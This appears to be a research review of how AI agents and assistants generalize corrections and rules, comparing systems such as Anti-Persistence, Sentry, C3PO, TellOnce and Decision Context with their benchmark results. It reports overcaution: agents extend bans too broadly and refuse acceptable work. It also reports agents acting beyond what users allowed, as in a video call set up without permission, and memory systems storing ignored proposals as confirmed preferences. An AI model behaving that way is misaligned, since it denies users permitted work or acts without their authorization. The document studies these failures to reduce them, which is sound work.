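The system calculates its objective from failures only, so the objective includes the failures that a broad rule corrects but not the successes that it spoils. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, and a new ban corrects 6 of the 10 failures but spoils 20 of the successes. The agent now succeeds at only 76 tasks, but the objective shows only the six corrections. A tool ban adopted after the budget email could look good in the same way, because the agendas that the agent had sent without trouble would not be among the failures.

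The test queries do include tasks that the agent could already do, so the gains in the table account for any such damage. But Llama 3.2 failed nearly three quarters of the random ToolHop queries without rules, so there were few successes for the rules to break. Leaving successes out of the data matters more for a capable agent, most of whose work is acceptable. Gao and colleagues list overgeneralization as a risk. The obvious fix is to add earlier successes to the data and penalize the rules for each one they turn into a failure.

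The formula also rewards extra corrections only when the rules correct more than half of the failures. The data cost is 97.1 bits if they correct 40 out of 100, but 93.4 bits if they correct 35. Below half, deleting a useful rule would therefore lower both parts of the cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimize the data cost, but say the system never gets there because it starts with rules that work well. This is plausible for the training failures, since each rule had to help with the query it came from. On random ToolHop queries, however, the starting rules raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

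It is also unclear how much the widening helped, because Gao and colleagues report its effect together with that of the deletions. The last stage added 3.5 and 1.8 points on random queries but only 1.0 and 0.9 on queries with unseen tools, where one would expect the largest gains if wider rules were responsible. All of these gains are small, since the ToolHop test sets have 70 and 51 queries, and one point on 51 queries is about half a query per run.

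Some of the rules seem too abstract. Two of the sample rules that Gao and colleagues print are nearly opposite ways to find someone's grandfather. One is to look up the relationship directly, and the other is to query each family link in turn. The right choice presumably depends on what the available tool can look up, but neither rule includes that condition. AIR, another 2026 system that generates rules for agents, also produced some rules that were too specific and some that were too abstract.

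### Working out the rule afresh each time

An agent could avoid committing itself to a ban by storing only its past attempts and their outcomes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose such a method, called Anti-Persistence, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar attempts, derives the guidance it needs, and discards that guidance afterward.

It can read the records directly, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a general strategy from successes, or write avoidance rules from failures. For avoidance rules, it reads up to five failed attempts, with one success for contrast. A language model then writes down what not to do and why.

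In a hypothetical example, an agent must heat an egg. Its records include an attempt to heat a tomato that failed because the agent wasn't holding it, so the new rule is to heat an object only while holding it. The rule covers the egg, and the agent never has to decide whether it also applies to objects outside this task.

To choose among the four options, the agent looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

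score = average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks retrieved, and n is how many of them used the option. The second term encourages the agent to try options it has rarely used. The average gives more weight to closely related and recent tasks. Writing guidance carries a small penalty because it takes an extra call to the model.

Wang and colleagues compared this with agents that stored records, stored rules, or stored both. They tested the agents on text versions of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives the percentage of new tasks on which each agent succeeded after ten rounds of practice, averaged over three runs.

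| Model and tasks | Reflexion | ExpeL | Records stored | Rules stored | Both stored | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
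| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, Gemma did slightly better with Reflexion on ALFWorld and with both kinds of memory on ScienceWorld. On average, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9 percent of tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for stored records and 49.0 percent for stored rules.

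Avoidance rules can't account for most of the improvement, because the agent chose to write them in only 14 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues limited Qwen3-Coder-Next to a single option for every task, the best choice was general strategies on ALFWorld and patterns of action on WebShop, both of which come from successes.

A narrower comparison used two versions of the agent that derived guidance in the same way, but only one kept it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success by 28 points on ALFWorld and 12 on WebShop with Llama-4-Scout, and by 3 and 7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next. A rule may do more harm after its original task because the agent then applies it under different conditions. But the comparison doesn't separate rules that were too broad from rules that were wrong.

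Wang and colleagues also propose that errors can persist after the rule that caused them is deleted. A bad rule shapes what the agent does, the agent records those actions, and a model that later draws lessons from the records may write the same rule again. Suppose an agent stops using email after the marked fault and uploads everything to a client portal for months. If its overseer then deletes the rule against email and the agent summarizes its log, it will find only uploads and may conclude that it should always use the portal.

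The evidence for this cycle is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules derived from attempts where the agent had seen a flagged rule were flagged more often than other new rules, by as much as 55 percentage points.

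However, an agent may retrieve a rule mostly on difficult tasks, and it would then tend to retrieve a newer rule on the same subject on those tasks too. Both rules would get flags even if neither did any harm. Wang and colleagues say that the association doesn't establish a causal effect. They also give no group sizes or margins of error, and had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

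An agent that derives the ban afresh from the marked fault each time never has to settle on one ban, an advantage similar to that of hypothesis averaging. But it may interpret the same fault differently at different times, and the overseer can't review bans that the agent has thrown away. She would have to rely on the log of skipped actions, so the log should list the records behind each decision.

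### Showing a lesson only when it applies

Even a well-worded rule can do harm if the agent misjudges when it applies. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shopping agent that had several rules for recovering from unsuccessful searches. It found a product that matched the request, but it kept comparing alternatives because of the rules and never bought anything.

The Sentry system withholds such lessons from the agent until it detects a matching failure. It checks the agent's current action and five most recent steps for problems such as loops or claims the evidence doesn't support. When it finds one, it shows the agent up to five lessons about the same type of failure. It then checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

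Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of test on whether failure lessons should stay visible. In one, they removed the failure lessons from ACE, a method in which the agent keeps a growing playbook of advice. In the other, they gave agents the same lessons on demand and also kept the whole playbook visible to some of them. WebShop scores are average rewards, and Mind2Web Replay scores are the share of a website task completed.

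| Test | Failure lessons always visible | Failure lessons not always visible |
|---|---|---|
| ACE on WebShop, lessons kept or removed | 0.335 | 0.391 |
| ACE on Mind2Web Replay, lessons kept or removed | 0.562 | 0.643 |
| Same playbook on WebShop, always visible or only on demand | 0.296 | 0.364 |

The last row is the most informative because the lessons were the same in both conditions. The always-visible playbook did worse even though the agent could still get the relevant lessons at the right moment. So the way a lesson reaches the agent can matter even when its wording stays the same. Showing a rule only in certain circumstances effectively narrows where it applies without rewriting it. However, the visible playbook also gave the agent more text to read, which may have distracted it.

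A trigger can be too broad as well. AgentGuard, an earlier system, warns an agent when its recent steps seem to have made no progress. In one shopping task, an unchanged page meant the agent was stuck in a loop, and the warning helped. In another, the page stayed the same because the agent had correctly selected product options, and the warning made it leave the page and lose those selections.

Sentry's interventions helped more often than they harmed. At 200 points where it would have stepped in, Ji and colleagues continued the task both with and without its guidance. The agent recovered from the immediate problem 60.5 percent of the time with guidance and 33.5 percent without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 cases, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Sentry itself judged whether the agent had recovered, but human reviewers agreed with 82 percent of a sample of those judgments.

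The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one might be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply. Ji and colleagues predict that the problem will grow as agents accumulate more lessons. It's easier to tell whether an agent has escaped from a loop than whether it has understood an overseer. A successful recovery shows that a lesson worked once, but not how many other situations it should cover.

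Sentry mostly responds after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the mistake is a disclosure. For the budget email, a similar system would have to show the agent the earlier fault before it acts, for example whenever it is about to give a client access to a document. The agent could then ignore the fault while booking rooms and still see it before using the shared channel. But somebody would have to choose that trigger, and "about to use email" would not cover the shared channel.

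### Testing breadth on its own

None of these experiments changes only how broad a rule is. RIMRULE's last stage comes closest, because it keeps the rules in the same form and makes some more general, but it also deletes others. Running that stage once with only generalization and once with only deletion would separate the two effects.

In a more direct test, researchers would write several rules from the same failure, each at a different level of generality, and give each agent one. After the budget email, one agent might read "don't email this draft to this client", another "don't email clients" and a third "don't show clients internal figures before a meeting". The rules should be about equally long and appear at the same moments, so that length and timing couldn't explain the results. Each agent would then get some tasks that would disclose internal figures and some harmless ones, such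 as sending an agenda.

The researchers would need to decide in advance why the email was wrong, and repeat the test with other reasons. They would also need to count both the violations each agent committed and the acceptable jobs it refused, because a test of only forbidden actions would always favor the broadest ban.

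## How far do assistants extend a user's correction?

An agent that derives rules from its own failures has to word them itself, but users often correct an assistant in words that usually contain part of the rule. Suppose the overseer had written, "Don't send clients internal figures before a meeting." The agent would know that neither email nor this particular draft was the problem. It would still have to decide whether she meant every client, whether a rounded total counts as an internal figure, and whether the instruction still applies next month.

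### One hundred corrections, tested on both sides

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper on the problem of assistants extending a correction too far. In one of its examples, a user tells an assistant not to use emojis in emails to a boss. An assistant that extends this too far would also drop them from messages to friends. The researchers collected 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some contexts. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

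They tested each piece of feedback on requests where it should apply and requests where it should not. One piece asks the assistant to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. A question about how to implement an algorithm in Python is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. Near-scope requests, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, resemble the in-scope ones but shouldn't trigger the feedback. For the overseer's rule about internal figures, emailing the client an agenda would be near scope.

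For most of the feedback, GPT-4 compared the corrected model's answer with the original model's to the same request. It gave a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means the new answer follows the feedback much better. For in-scope requests, the researchers averaged these scores. For the other requests, they averaged the size of the change in either direction, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Change out of scope |
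|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it applied, but the model's answers to other requests still changed a lot. Asking it to reason first halved that change but also reduced its adherence to the feedback by 41 percent. The model was Mistral 7B, a small one from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how often today's assistants make the same mistake.

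C3PO, the researchers' own method, trains the feedback into the model:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request where it could apply.
2. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each category. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
3. The model answers all of them without seeing the feedback.
4. For the in-scope requests only, the model revises its answers to follow the feedback.
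5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers to the originals, and to keep its original answers to all the other requests.

The last step minimizes a loss with three terms:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

L_DPO comes from direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of answers. For a revised answer y⁺ and an original answer y⁻, it is

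L_DPO = −log σ( log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the original one. L_SFT is the negative logarithm of the probability of the original answers, so it grows if the model becomes less likely to give them. λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the loss penalizes this.

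C3PO changed responses outside the feedback's scope 70 percent less than prompting did, but it also followed the feedback 17 percent less within that scope. The abstract reports a 30 percent reduction in overgeneralization, which is less than these averages imply. Stephan and colleagues weight the two measures equally, and by that standard C3PO is clearly the best method they tried.

Equal weights may not suit a ban. If one treats the scores as rough error rates and assumes that in-scope and out-of-scope requests are equally common, C3PO beats prompting only when a missed in-scope request is less than 3.1 times as bad as an unwanted change elsewhere:

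(0.503 − 0.150) / (0.677 − 0.563) = 3.1

At the nine-to-one ratio used earlier for violations, prompting would do better. But most of an assistant's work is unrelated to any one correction. If out-of-scope requests are ten times as common, the limit rises to about 31, and C3PO does better again.

The out-of-scope scores probably overstate the problem for every method. They count changes in any direction, so they also include ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

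### Sorting corrections before storing them

An assistant can also store a correction as text instead of updating its weights, but it then has to decide whether to keep the correction after the current task. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei that searches recent conversations for places where the user corrected the agent and sorts the corrections into three categories.

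| Category | What the system stores | Possible example after the budget email |
|---|---|---|
| Task-temporary | No new lasting memory | "Not this draft, I've already sent it." |
| Scenario-specific | The correction, with the conditions under which it applies | "No internal figures for clients who are still negotiating." |
| Long-term | A lasting fact, preference or constraint | "Never send anything outside the company without asking me." |

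The system can also use a task-temporary correction to delete a memory that should never have been permanent. Liang and colleagues say that a system that doesn't sort corrections might discard useful ones or turn temporary ones into unconditional rules.

Liang and colleagues score the whole system on answering questions about long conversations, merging conflicting memories, and completing spreadsheet tasks, but they don't test the sorting by itself. In one case they describe, the system was asked which invitation a tired user would accept. It first chose an afternoon of board games with friends, but after feedback it correctly chose coffee and shopping with one friend. The feedback had added a memory that applies only when the assistant helps the user explain her plans to friends, and it left her general preference for low-pressure plans unconditional. Liang and colleagues say this one case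 does not establish an overall gain.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separately tests a similar sorting step, in a layer for coding agents that turns corrections into stored rules. A language model first checks whether the user's message might contain a lasting correction. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. It then records what the user rejected, what remains acceptable, and what rule this may imply, quoting the user to support each point. The layer then compares the result with the stored rules and adds a rule, revises one or does nothing. Each rule has a scope, conditions and exceptions.

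For example, "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a lasting rule for the project, but "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" does not. If a user who likes short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference for short answers does not change.

Zhou and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions, covering 24 behaviors worded eight ways each. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied to only one task and postponed all 24 that didn't say when the rule should take effect. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions, and two judges agreed that it had preserved the behavior, scope and trigger in 105 of the 120. Results varied by model, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the system postponed only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

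The wording of these instructions largely revealed the correct labels, because the researchers had used it to set them. An overseer who flags an email without comment provides no wording. TellOnce creates no lasting rule when it cannot determine the behavior or the scope, so it would probably create none from the flag. That avoids an over-broad ban, but the agent might email the same draft to the same client next week.

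A system can lose the limits of even a clearly worded correction when it stores the correction in memory. Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out that users often correct the same behavior several times, so only the latest correction should count. Corrections also carry qualifiers, such as "for enterprise clients", which a system must keep when it applies the lesson to a new case.

Their system, Decision Context, waits until the user accepts the result and then condenses the whole chain of corrections into a rule. A language model then looks for the rule's trigger, which is the point in the original task where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. For the budget email, this might be just before the agent sent the client the file. The system shows the agent the rule when it reaches a similar point in a later task, so the trigger limits where the rule applies, even if the rule is worded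 more broadly.

### Remembering a correction and acting on it

An agent can have a rule in memory, with its scope intact, and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 142 cases in which one user had corrected a coding agent. They turned 19 into new tasks with 29 things to check, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, and built the stored rules from the other cases. Six models followed 31.6 percent of the user's preferences without any rules and 55.0 percent with all the rules in view. Showing only the relevant rules made little difference (54.0 percent). When the system also checked the agent's work against the rules, compliance rose to 70.1 percent.

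In the main experiments, language models played three users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. During a learning phase, these simulated users corrected the agent whenever it went against their profile. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. One set of tasks came from ClawArena, which gives agents files that change as they work, and the other from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference.

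| Agent and tasks | No memory | PGMem, the best competing system | TellOnce's rules shown as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
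| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, but these percentages count only violations of preferences that applied. An agent that also followed one project's rule in every other project would score just as well on this measure. Its task score might drop, and TellOnce's task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competitor's. But an agent can complete a task correctly while following a rule that nobody wanted there. The results therefore show that TellOnce makes corrections less likely to be applied too narrowly, but not that it keeps them from being applied too broadly.

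Another test gives some idea of the second risk. Zhou and colleagues checked which stored rules the system selected for 16 tasks as its library grew. With 47 rules, 84.8 percent of the selected rules were relevant, and the system found 93.3 percent of the rules it needed. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 70.2 and 80.0 percent. About three in ten of the rules the agent saw with the larger library were therefore meant for other situations, though it could still have recognized this from their stated conditions.

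The same language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and judged the final violations. If it misreads a preference the same way each time, the checks and the verdict will match each other but differ from a real user's judgment.

To test how realistic such simulated users are, Zhou and colleagues compared the procedure with records of five AI researchers at work. The simulator recognized 95 percent of the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and stayed silent at 94 percent of comparable moments when the researcher had not. But its feedback identified the preference behind the real correction only 67 percent of the time. Even with information about the person's habits, the simulator was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what was wrong, which is what an agent has to infer from an unexplained mark.

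In each of the 71 scenarios in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark, the user corrects the agent's work on one company and then asks about another. Some scenarios require the agent to apply the correction to the second company, and others require it not to. The table gives the average compliance of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7.

| What the scenarios test | No memory | Past conversations retrieved as text | Decision Context |
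|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule only under its condition (12 scenarios) | 8 | 53 | 95 |
| How far a rule generalizes (3) | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| Keeping rules to the right users and tasks (8) | 50 | 65 | 96 |
| All 71 scenarios | 10 | 55 | 95 |

The agent without memory does fairly well on the two middle rows because it has no correction to misapply. In one scenario, which tests whether an agent applies a correction to a case where it doesn't belong, the agent without memory and the final version of the memory system were right every time, while three earlier versions of the system were wrong every time.

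The final version's scores warrant some caution because Vahdat and Vaezipoor built both the system and the benchmark, and a few scenarios determine some of the averages. They also added several improvements at once, so the results don't show whether the triggers or the wording of the rules did more to keep corrections within their intended scope.

They also tried attaching a one-sentence reason to each rule. This left compliance unchanged or slightly lower on every model they tested, and they report that the model sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the rule. This seems to be only limited evidence against explaining bans to an agent, because the benchmark rewards compliance with the rule, and a reason is most useful in cases the rule's author didn't foresee. An agent could use the overseer's reason to work out the rule's scope when it stores the rule, and then see only the finished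 rule while it works.

### "For calls with Leah only"

Agents can exceed the limits of an instruction even when the user states them outright. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, gave agents long simulated histories of conversations with a user. In one, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls and the user answers, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." Later, the user asks for a call with Leah or, in a separate test, with an editor named Priya. With the whole conversation available, all four agents set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with Priya without asking. One of those three mentioned the restriction while setting up the call with Priya.

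The benchmark contains 160 scenarios of this type. Each has versions in which the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, revises it later or accepts it within limits. In the limited version, the agent should act when the user's condition holds and ask when it doesn't. It gets credit for a pair of tests only if it does both. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each agent got right.

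| What the agent could draw on | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier conversations | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| The full conversations | 7 | 30 | 5 | 43 |
| Mem0 | 15 | 23 | 3 | 23 |
| A-Mem | 12 | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| MemOS | 23 | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| LangMem | 17 | 32 | 12 | 27 |

The agents made at least one mistake in 57 to 100 percent of the pairs. These figures don't measure over-extension alone, because an agent also fails a pair by asking for permission it already has. Gemini with A-Mem scored zero, which could mean that it always acted or that it always asked. The agents ran on small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better.

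Better records helped somewhat. With only the proposals, Qwen got 17 percent of the pairs right and DeepSeek 12 percent. Adding what the user had agreed to raised the scores to 37 and 42 percent, but adding instructions on how to act on that information lowered both to 33 percent. Most pairs still contained a mistake even when the agent didn't have to find or interpret the user's answer.

The study's scenarios concern things the user allowed, so it can't show that agents would extend a ban in the same way. An agent that extends a permission too far does something nobody authorized, whereas extending a ban too far leads it to avoid something the user would have accepted. An agent focused on finishing its task might well interpret permissions broadly and bans narrowly.

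The versions in which the user ignored the proposal suggest another way that bans could become broader. In one, the assistant proposes choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user instead asks when her passport expires. LangMem recorded that she prefers such audiobooks, and all four agents later bought one for her without checking. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which recorded 86 to 100 percent of the ignored proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user.

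The same thing could happen after a marked fault. Suppose the agent replies, "Understood, I'll stop emailing clients," and the overseer doesn't answer. If the memory system then stores "the overseer doesn't want clients emailed", the agent's guess is now recorded as her instruction, and the agent would later have no reason to doubt it. TellOnce requires every rule to rest on the user's own words, which should prevent this because she never wrote that.

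Chen and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and where it applies. Before the agent does anything consequential, a separate check compares the action with the ledger. With the MemOS memory system, DeepSeek got 57 percent of the limited-acceptance pairs right with the ledger and 37 percent with a control that applied the same checks to the original conversation without a ledger. For Qwen, the difference was not statistically significant.

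### Corrections trained into the weights

A trained model doesn't have to find and apply a stored rule, but nobody writes down the rule it learns. Stephan and colleagues' other training methods show what happens when the training examples don't mark that rule's limits.

| Training method | Adherence in scope | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus the original answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 |
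| Preferring revised to original answers, in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO, which adds the original answers to other requests | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The last two rows use the same in-scope pairs. Without the extra terms in the loss, the model's answers to other requests changed more than three times as much.

The in-scope pairs can't prevent this. In the Python example, the narrow solution "answer Python coding questions with only code" and the general solution "answer everything with only code" produce the same answers to every in-scope request, so they have the same loss. Training will therefore tend to reach whichever is easier to get to from the model's starting weights. An agent reasoning about a marked fault under weak sampling also has to rely on its prior, but it can state that prior and change it. The preferences built into a training procedure are much harder to see.

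Adding the original answers to other requests, as examples of what remains acceptable, favors a narrower solution because the general one now gets those requests wrong. Near-scope requests, which resemble the corrected ones but fall outside the correction, are the most useful for teaching the model where the correction stops applying. A model can keep its old answers about Haitian history and still apply the correction too broadly to questions about programming languages.

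In another version of C3PO, Stephan and colleagues trained the model to match the original model's full set of probabilities for each next word, not just to keep the original's answers likely. This stricter constraint made the model follow the feedback substantially less where it should apply.

GPT-4 also decides where the boundary lies when it writes the near-scope requests. Suppose it takes "send" in the overseer's rule to mean "email", and lists posting figures in a shared channel as a near-scope request. Training would then teach the model to keep posting them, and the error might not show up in the out-of-scope score if GPT-4 misread the rule in the same way when writing the test requests.

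The researchers measured changes only in the behavior that the feedback addressed. For the Python example, they checked whether other answers turned into bare code, not whether the model had become less patient or less accurate. The test would largely miss changes like these, which are the kind Anthropic is concerned about when it says narrow training can alter a model's broader understanding of itself.

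### Inspecting and changing the scope

An overseer can read a stored rule in seconds and see whether it applies to "this client" or "all clients". TellOnce also keeps the feedback behind each rule, so she can check whether her feedback was that broad. But the rule's wording doesn't guarantee the agent's behavior. The agents that set up a video call with Priya had access to the exact words "For calls with Leah only". The overseer also has to test the agent on near-scope cases to learn how far a written correction reaches.

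When a correction is trained into a model, testing is almost the only way to find out how far the model extends it. A developer can read C3PO's training requests beforehand and move any that are wrongly marked as inside or outside the correction's scope. But the trained model may set the limit of that scope somewhere between the examples, and its weights contain no written rule to compare with what the user meant.

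A written rule is also easier to change than a trained correction. The overseer can replace "clients" with "clients who are still negotiating", and TellOnce starts using the updated rule at a later message from the user, once it is ready. To narrow a trained correction in the same way, a developer would have to write new examples and train again.

Removing a trained correction entirely may be simpler. Stephan and colleagues stored each correction as a LoRA, a small set of additional weights that leaves the original model unchanged, so a developer could presumably remove a correction by leaving out its weights. They also found that combining two LoRAs worked almost as well as using each alone, but they tested only ten pairs. An assistant might collect hundreds of corrections, some of which would conflict.

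As written corrections accumulate, they take up more room in the prompt, and TellOnce selected them less accurately as its library grew. Training a correction into the model avoids both problems. But training is more attractive for a correction whose limits many users have already tested than for one overseer's unexplained objection to a budget email. If a developer trained that objection into the model and put the boundary in the wrong place, nobody could find the mistake by reading a rule, and people might notice it only when a client never received an agenda.
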